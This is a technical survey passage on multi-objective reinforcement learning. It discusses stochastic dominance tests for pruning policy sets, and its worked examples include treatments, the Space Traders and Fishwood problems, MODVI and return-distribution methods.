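In one sample problem, Röpke and colleagues compared the best policy on the Pareto front with the best policy in the DUS for two decision makers. For the one whose utility is the product of the objectives, expected utility was 34.87 with the Pareto front policy and 49.59 with the DUS policy. For the one whose utility is the lower of the two objectives, the figures were 5.37 and 6.49. The same policy, which is not on the Pareto front, was best for both decision makers.

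### Can anyone choose among 639 distributions?

Röpke and colleagues want sets small enough for people to choose from, but the DUS of a large problem seems too big for that. Someone who goes through a DUS of 639 policies, keeping the better of each pair, has to make 638 comparisons. At a minute each, that takes more than ten hours, and a minute is not long for comparing two joint distributions. The CDUS, with about 340 policies, would still take more than five hours. The Pareto front has about 22 policies, which a committee could compare in one meeting.

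The argument that people find it easier to choose among actual alternatives than among hypothetical trade-offs is convincing when there are two treatments or five vaccines to choose from. When there are hundreds of policies, many of which probably differ very little, answering a few hypothetical questions may well be easier.

A more realistic use of the DUS is as a store of candidates. If the patient can state u, a program can compute the expected utility of every stored policy and show only the best one or two. Röpke and colleagues did something like this in their sample problem, where they supplied the utility functions themselves. If the patient can't state u, the program could present a few simple gambles to choose between, then shorten the list by ruling out utility functions that don't fit the answers. In either case nobody reads through the whole set, so its size mainly adds computing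 time, but the set must still contain the right policy.

### Whom the guarantee covers

The cross-derivative in the second theorem describes how the value of improving one objective depends on the level of the other. If it is negative, extra comfort matters less when efficacy is high, and the objectives are substitutes; if it is positive, extra comfort matters more, and they are complements. For u = v₁ × v₂ it equals 1 everywhere, so the guarantee does not cover the patient in the example.

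Richard (1975), in *Multivariate Risk Aversion, Utility Independence and Separable Utility Functions*, introduced the attitude behind this condition, multivariate risk aversion. A choice between two coin tosses illustrates it. The first toss gives a good result on one objective and a bad result on the other, and the coin decides which is which. The second gives either two good results or two bad ones. In both tosses, each objective has a 50% chance of a good result. A multivariate risk-averse person prefers the first toss because only the second can give bad results on both objectives. Health economists call this preference "correlation aversion" and its opposite "correlation seeking".

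Despite its name, multivariate risk aversion has little to do with ordinary risk aversion. Mosler and Scarsini (1991) point out in *Some Theory of Stochastic Dominance* that it is unrelated to whether the utility function is concave. Someone with the utility function √(v₁ × v₂) is cautious about both efficacy and comfort, but the cross-derivative is positive. Someone with √v₁ + √v₂ has a cross-derivative of 0, so the theorem covers them. They also prefer treatment B, which scores 1.34 against 1 for A. A patient with this second utility function would have made the treatment example match the theorem better.

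For medical decisions, most people may belong to the uncovered group. Attema, Frasch and L'Haridon (2020), in *Multivariate risk preferences in the QALY model*, gave 121 business students choices between gambles on quality of life and length of life. One gamble gave an even chance of 40 years at 40% of full health or 20 years at 60%. The other gave an even chance of 20 years at 40% or 40 years at 60%. On three questions of this kind, 116 of the 121 students mostly chose the gamble that paired longer life with better health. This makes sense if an extra year is worth more to a healthy person. Most of the students were also risk-averse about each objective separately.

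The students were 20 years old on average, had little experience of illness, and made only hypothetical choices. But the standard measure in health economics, the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), has the same feature, because it multiplies a value for quality of life by a value for length of life. In its simplest form, it gives the split gamble an average of 14 QALYs and the other gamble 16.

The result differs for other objectives. In *Measuring multivariate risk preferences in the health domain*, Attema, l'Haridon and Kuilen (2019) studied length of life and wealth and found correlation aversion for gains and correlation seeking for losses. So a program can't assume the sign of the cross-derivative without knowing something about the objectives and the person.

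### A treatment that the test wrongly removes

Suppose the patient with u = v₁ × v₂ has two other options. Treatment C returns (1.01, 0) or (0, 1.01) with equal probability, and treatment D returns (0, 0) or (1, 1) with equal probability. These are their CDFs:

| CDF at | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (0, 1.01) | (1.01, 0) | (1.01, 1.01) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment C | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Treatment D | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

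C's CDF is never above D's at any point. On each objective C scores 0 or 1.01 and D scores 0 or 1, so C is also better on the marginals. C distributionally dominates D, so the program removes D. But C always scores 0 on one objective, and its expected utility for this patient is 0, while D's is 0.5. The Pareto front, the convex hull, the ESR set, the DUS and the CDUS would all show this patient only treatment C.

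A formula makes clear what goes wrong. Hayes and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for ESR dominance, under the same condition on the cross-derivative, using integration by parts. If no return exceeds M on either objective, the same method gives

E[u(X)] − E[u(Y)] = ∫ u₁(s, M) (F_Y,₁(s) − F_X,₁(s)) ds + ∫ u₂(M, t) (F_Y,₂(t) − F_X,₂(t)) dt − ∬ u₁₂(s, t) (F_Y(s, t) − F_X(s, t)) ds dt

Here u₁ and u₂ are the derivatives of u with respect to each objective, u₁₂ is the cross-derivative, and F_X,₁ is the marginal CDF of X on the first objective. The first two terms compare the marginals, and the third depends on how the objectives vary together. If X dominates Y, every difference between CDFs is at least 0. The first two terms are then never negative, and neither is the third as long as u₁₂ ≤ 0. If u₁₂ is positive, the third term counts against X. For C and D, with M = 1.01 and the product utility,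 the three terms are about

0.005 + 0.005 − 0.510 = −0.5

C's slightly better scores are worth 0.01 in total, and the way it pairs them costs 0.51.

Röpke and colleagues were aware of part of this problem. In their appendix, they apply a smoothed version of the product utility to X and Y, the pair from the start of this section, and Y scores higher (9.74 against 8.55) despite having the higher CDF. The DUS keeps Y because X and Y have identical marginals. Treatments C and D show that the DUS stops keeping such an option as soon as the dominating option is slightly better on the marginals.

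In the sample problem with the expected utilities of 49.59 and 6.49, both decision makers regard the objectives as complements, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that their best policy is in the DUS. The DUS did contain a much better policy for them than the Pareto front did, but DIMOQ may have removed an even better one while computing the set.

### Two tests that disagree

The two definitions of ESR dominance disagree about treatments A and D, which have the same returns as the two coin tosses in the vaccine case. One definition, here called the exceedance test, uses the probability that a return Pareto dominates v, so a return equal to v doesn't count.

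| Probability of a return that | Treatment A | Treatment D |
|---|---|---|
| is at most 0 on both objectives | 0 | 0.5 |
| Pareto dominates (0, 0) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Pareto dominates (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.5 |

Under the CDF test, A dominates D. Under the exceedance test, neither dominates, because A scores higher at (0, 0) and D scores higher at (0.5, 0.5). A scores higher at (0, 0) only because a return of exactly (0, 0) doesn't Pareto dominate itself. If the test also counted returns equal to v, both treatments would score 1 at that point and D would score at least as high as A everywhere. D would then dominate A, the opposite of the CDF test's result.

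With two objectives, a lower CDF guarantees a higher expected utility for people who see the objectives as substitutes. For people who see them as complements, the guarantee comes from a higher probability of reaching every v, with ties counted. *The Comparison of Multi-Dimensioned Distributions of Economic Status* (Atkinson and Bourguignon, 1982) covered both signs of the utility function's cross-derivative in work on measuring inequality. Hayes and colleagues cite these results and leave the positive case, where the objectives are complements, to future work.

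A program could be cautious and remove a policy only if the same rival beats it on both tests. That would protect everyone whose utility function has a cross-derivative that keeps the same sign throughout. It would keep treatment D for the patient with the product utility and still remove vaccines 2, 4 and 5.

The conditions are harder to interpret with three or more objectives. *Dominance Conditions for Multivariate Utility Functions* (Scarsini, 1988) gives conditions for any number of objectives, based on risk aversion over one objective, two objectives and so on up to all of them. With three objectives, the CDF test requires the derivative of utility with respect to all three together to be at least 0, in addition to the conditions on each pair. Few patients could say whether their preferences meet this requirement.

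### A test that is safe for everyone

Tarp and Østerdal (2007), in *Multivariate Discrete First Order Stochastic Dominance*, describe a test that makes no assumption about cross-derivatives. It checks every lower set, meaning any set of returns that also contains all returns worse than its members, whereas the CDF test checks only rectangular regions. X has at least as high an expected utility as Y for every non-decreasing utility function exactly when there is no lower set that X is more likely than Y to fall in. Tarp and Østerdal prove that this is also equivalent to being able to turn X into Y by moving probability to worse outcomes.

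C's returns always fall in the lower set where at least one objective is 0 or less, but D's do so only half the time, so C doesn't dominate D. The CDF test misses this because the set isn't a single rectangle.

The number of lower sets grows quickly with the number of possible scores. With two objectives, three scores per objective give 18 inequalities to check. Six scores, as in the vaccine ratings, give 922, compared with 35 for the CDF test, and eleven give more than 700,000. A program doesn't have to check them one by one. Volker Strassen proved in 1965 that X passes the test exactly when the outcomes of X and Y can be paired up, with their probabilities, so that X's outcome is at least as good as Y's on every objective in every pair. Finding such a pairing is a transportation problem, like planning shipments from warehouses to shops, and standard software solves it. C fails because half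 of its probability has to pair with D's (1, 1), and neither of C's outcomes is that good on both objectives.

The drawback is that this test removes fewer policies. Any policy it removes is also missing from the DUS, so it leaves a set at least as large as the DUS, which is already too long to read through. Light (2026), in *Tractable Relaxations of Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and CVaR*, makes a similar objection, that exact dominance treats a near miss the same as a complete failure. Light compared two groups of online sellers on several measures of delivery and customer satisfaction. One group had better averages on every measure but didn't dominate the other, because it did slightly worse in a small part of the distribution of one carrier-transit measure.

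Light proposes allowing some losses if gains elsewhere make up for them. In the simplest version, one gives each objective a weight, pairs the outcomes of X and Y as before, and separately adds up the expected losses and expected gains from switching from Y to X. X dominates Y at tolerance γ if some pairing keeps the losses to at most γ times the gains. At a tolerance of 0, this is the exact test, and at 1, it compares only the weighted averages.

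With equal weights, switching from D to C brings an expected loss of 0.5 and an expected gain of 0.51 under any pairing. C therefore dominates D only at a tolerance of 0.5/0.51 = 0.98 or more, which is almost the same as comparing averages. Switching from B to A brings an expected loss of 0.45 and an expected gain of 0.55, so A dominates B only at a tolerance of 0.82 or more. A program with a tolerance of 0.1 would keep both B and D among the patient's options and remove policies whose only advantage over another policy is tiny.

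Light applies this only to pairs of options, so how much it would shorten the large sets that DIMOQ produces is still unknown. It also requires someone to choose weights for the objectives before the patient has been asked about them, and the guarantee covers only people whose marginal utility for each objective stays within certain bounds. These bounds narrow as the tolerance rises, so a shorter list again protects fewer people.

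## Space Traders: chance events in a sequence of decisions

Choosing a vaccine or a treatment is a single decision. When a policy involves several decisions with chance events between them, a program that works with averages can pick the wrong policy even for someone who cares only about averages. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, 2020) showed this with a small problem called Space Traders.

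A ship carries cargo from its home planet, A, to planet B and returns with the payment. On each leg it can fly directly, take an indirect route or teleport. Pirates may intercept it on any route except the indirect one, and an interception ends the trip. The first objective is success, which is 1 if the ship gets home and 0 otherwise. The second is time, written as a negative number.

| Planet | Route | Chance of getting through | Reward if it gets through | Reward if it fails | Average reward |
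|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Indirect | 100% | (0, −12) | none | (0, −12) |
| A | Direct | 90% | (0, −6) | (0, −1) | (0, −5.5) |
| A | Teleport | 85% | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| B | Indirect | 100% | (1, −10) | none | (1, −10) |
| B | Direct | 90% | (1, −8) | (0, −7) | (0.9, −7.9) |
| B | Teleport | 85% | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.85, 0) |

Each of the two legs has three possible routes, so there are nine policies. Policies are named by the route from A followed by the route from B, so DI means direct on the way out and indirect on the way home.

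| From A | Then indirect | Then direct | Then teleport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | II: (1, −22) | ID: (0.9, −19.9) | IT: (0.85, −12) |
| Direct | DI: (0.9, −14.5) | DD: (0.81, −12.61) | DT: (0.765, −5.5) |
| Teleport | TI: (0.85, −8.5) | TD: (0.765, −6.715) | TT: (0.7225, 0) |

The owner wants at least 88% of trips to succeed and, subject to that, the shortest average time. Researchers call this kind of utility function thresholded lexicographic ordering. Only the policies II, ID and DI reach 88%, and DI is the fastest of them, so the owner wants DI.

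A single trip either succeeds or fails, so a target of 88% makes sense only as an average over many trips. SER is therefore the right criterion. Anyone with the table of nine vectors can look up the answer, but a program that builds its policy one planet at a time has difficulty finding it.

### How the program ends up with ID

Multi-objective Q-learning is a common way to learn such policies. For every state s and action a, the program stores a vector Q(s, a), its estimate of the average return from taking a in s and then acting as well as possible. To choose an action, it adds the average rewards of the steps already taken to each Q(s, a) and applies the utility function to the sums. In Space Traders, this leads to the wrong policy even if every estimate is exact:

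1. At B, the success reward so far is 0, whichever route the ship took from A. Teleporting has a success rate of 0.85, which is too low. The direct and indirect routes, at 0.9 and 1, both pass.
2. The direct route is faster (7.9 against 10), so the program always flies home directly.
3. At A, the program now compares only ID, DD and TD. Their success rates are 0.9, 0.81 and 0.765.
4. Only ID passes, so the program picks ID.

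ID succeeds exactly as often as DI but takes 5.4 units longer on average, so DI Pareto dominates it. No one who prefers faster trips should choose ID.

The mistake happens at B. The owner accepts a failure rate of up to 12% for the whole trip. A direct flight from A uses up 10 percentage points of that, so ships that reach B need a success rate of at least 0.88/0.9, or 97.8%, on the way home. Only the indirect route is that safe. But the vectors at B cover only what happens from B onwards, and the rewards so far cover only the path this ship took, so neither includes the ships that pirates intercepted on the first leg.

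Bryce, Cushing and Kambhampati described the same difficulty for planning algorithms in 2007. To choose correctly on one branch, a program needs the returns on all the other branches and the probability of each branch.

### Why the Bellman equation breaks

Q-learning relies on the Bellman equation. With a single reward r, the value of a state s under the best policy is

V\*(s) = max over a of E[r + γV\*(s′)]

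where s′ is the next state. The best plan thus consists of a first action followed by the best plan from wherever that action leads. A program can solve the last state first and work backwards.

With vectors, the equation still holds for the average return of a fixed policy, one objective at a time. But the best plan may no longer contain the best plan for each later state. Write b for the reward accrued so far and G for the return still to come, with γ = 1. If u is non-linear, then in general

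max E[u(b + G)] ≠ u(b) + max E[u(G)]

and different policies may achieve the two maxima. Suppose, for example, that a trader gets paid only for returning within 16 units of time and judges each trip by itself. After a direct flight from A, which takes 6 units, the best route from B is the indirect one, which is certain to get home exactly on time. After an indirect flight, which takes 12, only teleporting can meet the deadline. B has no single best action.

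For this trader, it is enough to add the accrued reward to the description of the state, as the Fishwood case shows. ESR is a weighted average over all possible histories, so the program can make the best choice for each history separately. That doesn't work for the owner, who uses SER. Let p be the probability of reaching B, x the average return of the trips that reach it, and y the average return of those that don't. The owner's utility is u(px + (1 − p)y), and in general

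u(px + (1 − p)y) ≠ pu(x) + (1 − p)u(y)

The best x therefore depends on p and y. For DI, p is 0.9, x is (1, −16) and y is (0, −1), so the average is (0.9, −14.5). A program choosing an action at B doesn't have p or y, even if it has the reward accrued so far.

A linear utility function would make the Bellman equation valid again, but no linear weights make DI the best policy. If the ship follows II on a third of its trips and TI on the rest, the average is (0.9, −13), which is better than DI. So for any linear weights, at least one of those two policies scores higher than DI.

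This also makes DI a slightly odd policy to aim for. An owner who cares only about averages could use II on one trip in five and TI on the other four. This mix averages (0.88, −11.2), which meets the target and is 3.3 units faster than DI. DI is the best choice only if the owner needs one fixed policy without randomness or alternation, as researchers have assumed in work on this problem.

### Three attempted remedies

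Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2025), in *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments*, tried to get Q-learning to find DI. They ran each method 20 times, with 20,000 simulated trips per run, and counted the runs that ended with DI. They did this once with a constant learning rate and once with a rate that fell to zero during training. The learning rate is the weight that the latest trip gets when the program updates an estimate. Ding, Vamplew and colleagues' 2024 preprint of the paper has the full counts for the original problem:

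| Method | Runs that found DI, constant rate | Runs that found DI, falling rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary multi-objective Q-learning | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Redesigned rewards | 10 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Statistics from all trips (MOSS) | 15 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Choosing whole policies | 14 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

With a constant learning rate, ordinary Q-learning ended with ID in 13 runs, II in four, IT in two and DI, the correct policy, in one. That success was apparently luck, because when a falling learning rate made the estimates more accurate, the program ended with ID every time.

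The redesigned rewards give a success reward of −1 when pirates intercept the ship, and the matching threshold is 0.88 × 1 + 0.12 × (−1) = 0.76. A ship that has flown directly to B now has an average accrued success reward of −0.1. Adding this to the values at B gives 0.7 for the direct route and 0.9 for the indirect one, so the program picks the indirect route. These sums are too high because they treat every ship as if it reached B. The true averages for DD and DI are 0.62 and 0.8, which happen to lie on the same sides of 0.76 as the sums.

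To test whether this would work more generally, Ding and colleagues added an intermediate state to the direct route from A, which delays the penalty by a step. The accrued success reward at B is then 0 again, and the program returns to ID. It found DI in none of the 20 runs with a constant rate.

MOSS, short for multi-objective stochastic state Q-learning, also records how often trips reach each state and how the trips that don't reach it turn out. At B it can then calculate that flying home directly would succeed in only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of all trips. When Ding and colleagues swapped the times of the two legs, which makes ID the right answer, MOSS still chose DI in all 20 runs with a falling rate.

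MOSS's statistics include trips on which the program was trying other routes. Every ship reaches B under ID, but some of these exploratory trips don't. Once fewer than 97.8% of recorded trips reach B, the direct route home appears to miss the 88% target.

The third method learns a single average vector for each of the nine policies and commits to one policy before the ship leaves, so it makes no local decisions. With a falling rate, it failed in only one run across all versions of the problem. But the number of policies is the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states, so three actions and 20 states allow about 3.5 billion policies.

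Ding and colleagues also discuss K-learning, a 2024 algorithm by Vincent that finds the right policy in most runs by making its values depend on the whole path so far. Its memory use grows exponentially with the number of states. Ding and colleagues consider policy-gradient methods more promising for large problems, because these adjust the whole policy at once instead of choosing separately at each state.

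### Noise near a threshold

The third method makes no local decisions, but it still failed in six of 20 runs with a constant rate because its estimates were noisy. At a rate of 0.01, the estimated success rate of DI has a standard deviation of about 0.021, and its true value is only 0.02 above the threshold, so DI will look unacceptable roughly one time in six. In one run, DD temporarily looked like the best policy after a streak of lucky trips, although its true success rate is only 81%.

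With a threshold, a small error can make the program accept an option that the owner considers far worse than the best one, whereas with a single reward, an equally small error can only lead it to an action nearly as good as the best.

Errors can matter even when they are the same for every option. Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues (2024), in *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with ten policies for a treasure-hunting submarine, with treasure and time as the objectives. Adding a constant to every estimate never changed the choice under linear utility. With a threshold of −13 for time, adding 2.5 moved a policy with a true return of (18.5, −14) from eighth place to first, because it now appeared to meet the time limit.

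### Value function interference

In Space Traders, the program's averages are correct and the owner cares about averages. Under ESR, storing an average can itself cause the wrong choice, because the average may have a different utility from every return that went into it. Vamplew and colleagues call this value function interference.

One example has three objectives and the utility function u = 2x₁ − x₂x₃, where x₂ and x₃ are always negative. The first action returns (7, −1, −5) or (7, −5, −1) with equal probability. The second always returns (8, −3, −3).

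| Action | Utility of each possible return | Stored average | Utility of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 14 − 5 = 9 in both cases | (7, −3, −3) | 14 − 9 = 5 |
| Second | 16 − 9 = 7 | (8, −3, −3) | 7 |

The first action always gives a utility of 9, but the program scores it at 5 and ranks the second action higher. Vamplew and colleagues ran 100 trials for each of many combinations of settings. At learning rates up to 0.7, all trials but one ended with the wrong action. Only very high rates worked, presumably because they keep the stored vector close to the latest return instead of letting it become a true average. Such rates are unlikely to work in larger problems with chance events.

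Interference can occur even without chance events in the environment. Suppose the first action leads to a state where the program can choose between (7, −1, −5) and (7, −5, −1). Both have a utility of 9, so the program breaks the tie at random, and the value it stores for the earlier state drifts towards (7, −3, −3). It then avoids the better branch because it averaged two equally good ways of continuing. This can't happen with a single reward, because two equally good actions must have the same average.

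Always breaking ties in favour of the action listed first reduced the number of trials that ended with the wrong policy by 1,493, or almost 30% of all trials. It didn't eliminate the problem, because the action the program rates best also changes while it learns, and the stored value then mixes old and new choices. Making one of the tied actions worse by 0.0001 on the first objective led to the right policy in almost all trials.

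### The distributional Bellman recursion

The alternative is to store the return distribution. If Z(s, a) is the random return from taking action a in state s, then for a fixed policy

Z(s, a) =ᴰ r + γZ(s′, a′)

where a′ is the next action and =ᴰ means that both sides have the same distribution. Hayes adapts this recursion from work by Marc Bellemare and colleagues on single rewards in 2017. It holds whatever the utility function is, because it doesn't involve one. To apply it, a program shifts each possible later return by the reward for the current step, then weights it by the probability of getting there.

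We can do this by hand for TD, starting with the second leg. The direct route from B returns (1, −8) with probability 0.9 and (0, −7) with probability 0.1. Teleporting from A takes no time and reaches B with probability 0.85, so the whole trip has three possible returns:

(1, −8) with probability 0.85 × 0.9 = 0.765

(0, −7) with probability 0.85 × 0.1 = 0.085

(0, 0) with probability 0.15

The average is (0.765, −6.715), as in the table of policies. The distribution also shows that most failed trips end at once and the others waste 7 units of time.

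### Multi-objective distributional value iteration

Hayes's algorithm, multi-objective distributional value iteration (MODVI), uses this recursion to compute the kind of ESR set used in the vaccine case, but for problems with several steps. It combines and prunes sets of distributions much as DIMOQ does in the treatment case, but it tests for ESR dominance and requires the transition probabilities from the start. Each state's set starts with one distribution, a return of zero with certainty, and MODVI updates the sets until they stop changing.

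At B, none of the three routes ESR-dominates another, so MODVI keeps them all. At A, it therefore has nine distributions to compare, one for each policy. It removes ID, IT and DD, leaving six:

| Policy | Possible returns (success, time) | On the Pareto front? |
|---|---|---|
| II | (1, −22) always | Yes |
| DI | (1, −16) at 90%; (0, −1) at 10% | Yes |
| TI | (1, −10) at 85%; (0, 0) at 15% | Yes |
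| DT | (1, −6) at 76.5%; (0, −6) at 13.5%; (0, −1) at 10% | Yes |
| TD | (1, −8) at 76.5%; (0, −7) at 8.5%; (0, 0) at 15% | No |
| TT | (1, 0) at 72.25%; (0, 0) at 27.75% | Yes |

The CDF test can remove options that some people would want, as the treatment case showed, but it does no harm here. DI, for instance, succeeds as often as ID and takes less time whether the trip succeeds or fails. TI is better than IT and DD in the same sense, because moving probability to better outcomes turns either of them into TI.

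TD is not on the Pareto front because DT has the same success rate and is faster on average. But DT wastes at least 6 units of time on a failed trip in 13.5% of cases, compared with 8.5% for TD. Suppose a trader earns 1 for getting home within 8 units and nothing for returning later, and loses 0.01 for every unit spent on a failed trip. TD then has an expected utility of 0.759, against 0.756 for DT and 0.7225 for TT, and the other policies score 0 or less. TD's advantage is tiny, but a trader who saw only the Pareto front couldn't choose the best policy.

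Hayes also tested MODVI on Resource Gathering, where an agent collects two resources on a grid and may cross squares where enemies attack with 10% probability. The ESR set has eight policies, and their distributions show these risks directly. One policy collects both resources in 18 steps without risk, another takes 14 steps with a 10% chance of an attack, and a third takes 12 steps with a 19% chance.

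### Which failures does this cure?

MODVI finds DI, and the owner can identify it by averaging each of the six distributions. In any problem, if one distribution ESR-dominates another, its average on every objective is at least as high, so removing the dominated one never leaves an SER decision maker worse off.

MODVI gets the local decisions right because it keeps all three routes at B until it has compared complete trips, not because it stores distributions. A program that kept a set of expected value vectors at B would also find DI. Storing one distribution per route would not help if the program still chose a single route at B, because the direct route would still average (0.9, −7.9), which passes the threshold and is faster than the indirect route. Ding and colleagues suggest that distributional methods might help with both local decisions and noise, but for local decisions that seems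 true only if the program also keeps several options open.

In value function interference, by contrast, the return distribution provides the missing information. Vamplew and colleagues point out that a program that has stored both returns of the first action can compute 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 9 = 9 and choose correctly. They also mention a method that avoids the problem by learning utilities directly, but it needs the utility function in advance and can't produce a set of policies for different people.

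MODVI avoids noise only because someone supplies the exact probabilities, so it doesn't solve the problem of noise near a threshold. If that person put the direct route's chance of getting through at 87% instead of 90%, DI would appear to miss the target and the owner would reject it.

Keeping many policies available also takes a lot of computation and memory. MODVI removed only three of the nine policies here, and ten legs instead of two would give 59,049 combinations of routes before any pruning. Each distribution also needs its own table, and Hayes used 529 cells per table in Space Traders. As with the vaccines, such tables soon become too large, and the linked rewards case describes ways to approximate them.

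## Fishwood: learning a policy when each run counts

Fishwood is a small test problem from Roijers, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2018), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for the Expected Utility of the Return*. An agent spends each step of a run either at a river, where it may catch a fish, or in the woods, where it may find a piece of wood. Cooking a fish takes two pieces of wood, and only cooked fish count:

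u = min(fish, ⌊wood/2⌋)

The brackets mean rounding down. *Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithms for Risk-Aware and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Hayes, Reymond and colleagues, 2022) uses runs of 13 steps. Each step at the river has a 25% chance of yielding a fish, and each step in the woods has a 65% chance of yielding wood. Nothing carries over to the next run, so ESR is the right criterion.

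Averages are misleading here. Suppose the agent tosses a coin to decide whether to spend the whole run at the river or in the woods. It averages 1.625 fish and 4.225 pieces of wood, so its SER is 1.625 meals. But it never eats, because it never has both fish and wood in the same run. A fixed schedule of six steps at the river and seven in the woods has a slightly lower SER, 1.5 meals, but usually produces a meal.

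| Policy | No meal | 1 meal | 2 meals | 3 or more | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Six steps at the river, seven in the woods | 19% | 44% | 33% | 4% | 1.23 |
| One meal at a time | 6% | 41% | 45% | 8% | 1.54 |

The last policy gathers two pieces of wood, fishes until it has a fish, then starts on the next meal. A run with k meals needs k fish and 2k pieces of wood, and the number of tries these take doesn't depend on their order. So if the agent can choose its place freely at each step, finishing one meal before starting the next gives the best possible chance of at least k meals, for every k.

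### Why the best action depends on accrued reward

The fixed schedule is the best that an agent can do if it knows only where it is and how many steps remain. To reach 1.54 it also has to know what it has gathered. The last step shows why:

| Fish so far | Wood so far | Expected utility of fishing | Expected utility of gathering wood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 4 | 1.25 | 1 |
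| 2 | 3 | 1 | 1.65 |

In all four rows, one step remains and the chances at each place are the same. Only the accrued reward differs, and that difference reverses the choice.

Earlier steps work the same way. Hayes and colleagues note that an agent with two pieces of wood and five steps left should go fishing, which gives it a 1 − 0.75⁵, or 76%, chance of catching at least one fish. They also give the example of investment bankers before the 2008 financial crash, many of whom had a guaranteed salary plus a bonus that depended on their returns. A banker who had already lost money could earn a bonus only by taking larger and larger risks, which was the rational policy for someone with that utility function.

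### Turning the problem into an ordinary one

The Space Traders case showed that a non-linear utility function breaks the Bellman equation. Under ESR there is a simple repair, which Röpke, Roijers and colleagues (2024), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Objective Environments with a Distributional Critic*, state as a theorem. For a problem with a finite number of steps and a known utility function, build a new problem as follows:

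1. Replace each state s with the pair (s, b), where b is the accrued reward.
2. Pay a reward of 0 at every step except the last.
3. At the last step, pay u(b), where b is now the return of the whole run.

Every policy has the same value in the new problem as under ESR in the old one. A run of the new problem gives a total reward of u(b), and b at the end of the run is the return G, so the expected total reward is E[u(G)]. The reward is now a single number, so the Bellman equation holds again and any standard method can solve the problem. The state has to include the number of steps left, and the program must not discount the final reward, because discounting would make a run's value depend on when it ends.

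Röpke and colleagues write that people had long used this trick but that a formal proof seemed to be missing. In fact Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Distributional Pareto-Optimal Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, had already proved something very similar. In their version, each step pays the change in utility that it causes:

reward at step t = γ⁻ᵗ × (u(bₜ₊₁) − u(bₜ))

The factor γ⁻ᵗ cancels the discount. When the program sums the rewards over a run, the intermediate terms cancel and u(G) − u(0) remains. In Fishwood, the agent receives a reward of 1 each time it completes a meal, instead of the reward for all meals at the end. It should learn faster this way because the reward comes sooner after the actions that helped.

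A larger problem is the number of situations the agent must handle. In a 13-step run of Fishwood, the agent might have to choose at any of 455 combinations of step, fish and wood, compared with 13 steps. A computer can solve a problem of that size instantly by working backwards. With 100 steps there are 171,700 combinations, and if rewards can take any value, the same accrued reward may never occur twice. Large problems therefore need neural networks, which can generalise from one accrued reward to similar ones.

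### What a return distribution still adds

By the theorem, a program that knows the utility function u can act well under ESR without a return distribution. It needs only one number for each pair (s, b), the expected utility from there on. This number already reflects rare disasters to the extent that u does. The vaccine and treatment cases needed whole distributions because nobody knew the utility function when the program had to discard options.

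Return distributions still have some uses when u is known. They are easier to interpret than an expected utility. An owner who sees only an expected utility of 1.54 can't tell that 6% of the agent's runs end without a meal, which matters if the owner has to survive on the meals. Return distributions can also show that u is wrong, because an owner who is shocked by the 6% has preferences that u leaves out.

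A stored joint distribution of fish and wood also lets a program judge an existing policy by a new utility function. Suppose the owner buys a stove that needs only one piece of wood per fish. The program can compute from the distribution how many meals the old policy would now yield. If it had stored only the expected utility, it would have to run the policy again.

But this gives the value of the old policy, and a different policy is best for the new stove. Röpke and colleagues prove a limit on how much more training could achieve. If f is the old utility function and g the new one, the best expected utility under g is at most the best expected utility under f plus the largest difference between f and g on any return. When the two functions are close everywhere, retraining may not be worth the effort.

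However, the bound can be very loose. In a 13-step run, the two stoves can differ by up to three meals, for example with six fish and six pieces of wood. The bound is therefore 1.54 + 3 = 4.54 meals, while the best policy for the new stove averages about 2.15. The gap is large because the bound uses the return where the functions differ most, even if that return almost never occurs.

### Optimising the tail itself

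Some people want to optimise a statistic of the tail directly, such as CVaR, the average over the worst x% of runs for a chosen x. The worst 10% of runs average 0.37 meals under the policy that makes one meal at a time and 0 under the fixed schedule.

CVaR doesn't look like an expected utility, but it's closely related to one. For the worst share α of runs,

CVaR = max over c of ( c − E[max(c − G, 0)] / α )

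where G is a single quantity, such as the number of meals. For a fixed target c, the agent only has to minimise its expected shortfall below c, which is an ordinary ESR problem. The program can solve this for each possible target and keep the best result.

Pires and colleagues (2025) develop this idea in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*. They add the reward accrued so far, which they call the agent's stock, to the state while the program learns return distributions. Their method can optimise CVaR and can also keep accumulated quantities close to a target, as a body does with its temperature. They also study which goals the approach can't handle. Roughly, the approach requires that a plan with the better distribution in every possible situation still be better when those situations are mixed by their probabilities.

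A popular way of penalising risk fails this condition. It takes the mean utility and subtracts β times the standard deviation. Suppose a run ends with a utility of 0 half the time, whatever the agent does, and in the other half the agent can choose between 1 and 3. With β = 2:

Choosing 1: 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = −0.5

Choosing 3: 1.5 − 2 × 1.5 = −1.5

So before the run starts, taking 1 scores higher under the formula. Once the agent faces the choice, no uncertainty remains, and taking 3 scores higher under the same formula. The same problem arose in the Space Traders case, where the best local decision depended on branches that never happened. This example also shows that standard deviation is a poor measure of danger, because here it penalises a better result that adds no risk.

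### Learning from complete runs

Roijers and colleagues introduced Fishwood together with an algorithm, expected utility policy gradient (EUPG). EUPG trains a neural network π that takes the state, the accrued reward and the time, and gives a probability for each action. After each run it adjusts the network to reduce

L = −Σ u(bₜ + Gₜ) × log π(aₜ | sₜ, bₜ, t)

Here bₜ is the reward collected before step t and Gₜ is the reward from step t on. Their sum is the return of the whole run. Reducing L makes the actions from high-utility runs more likely.

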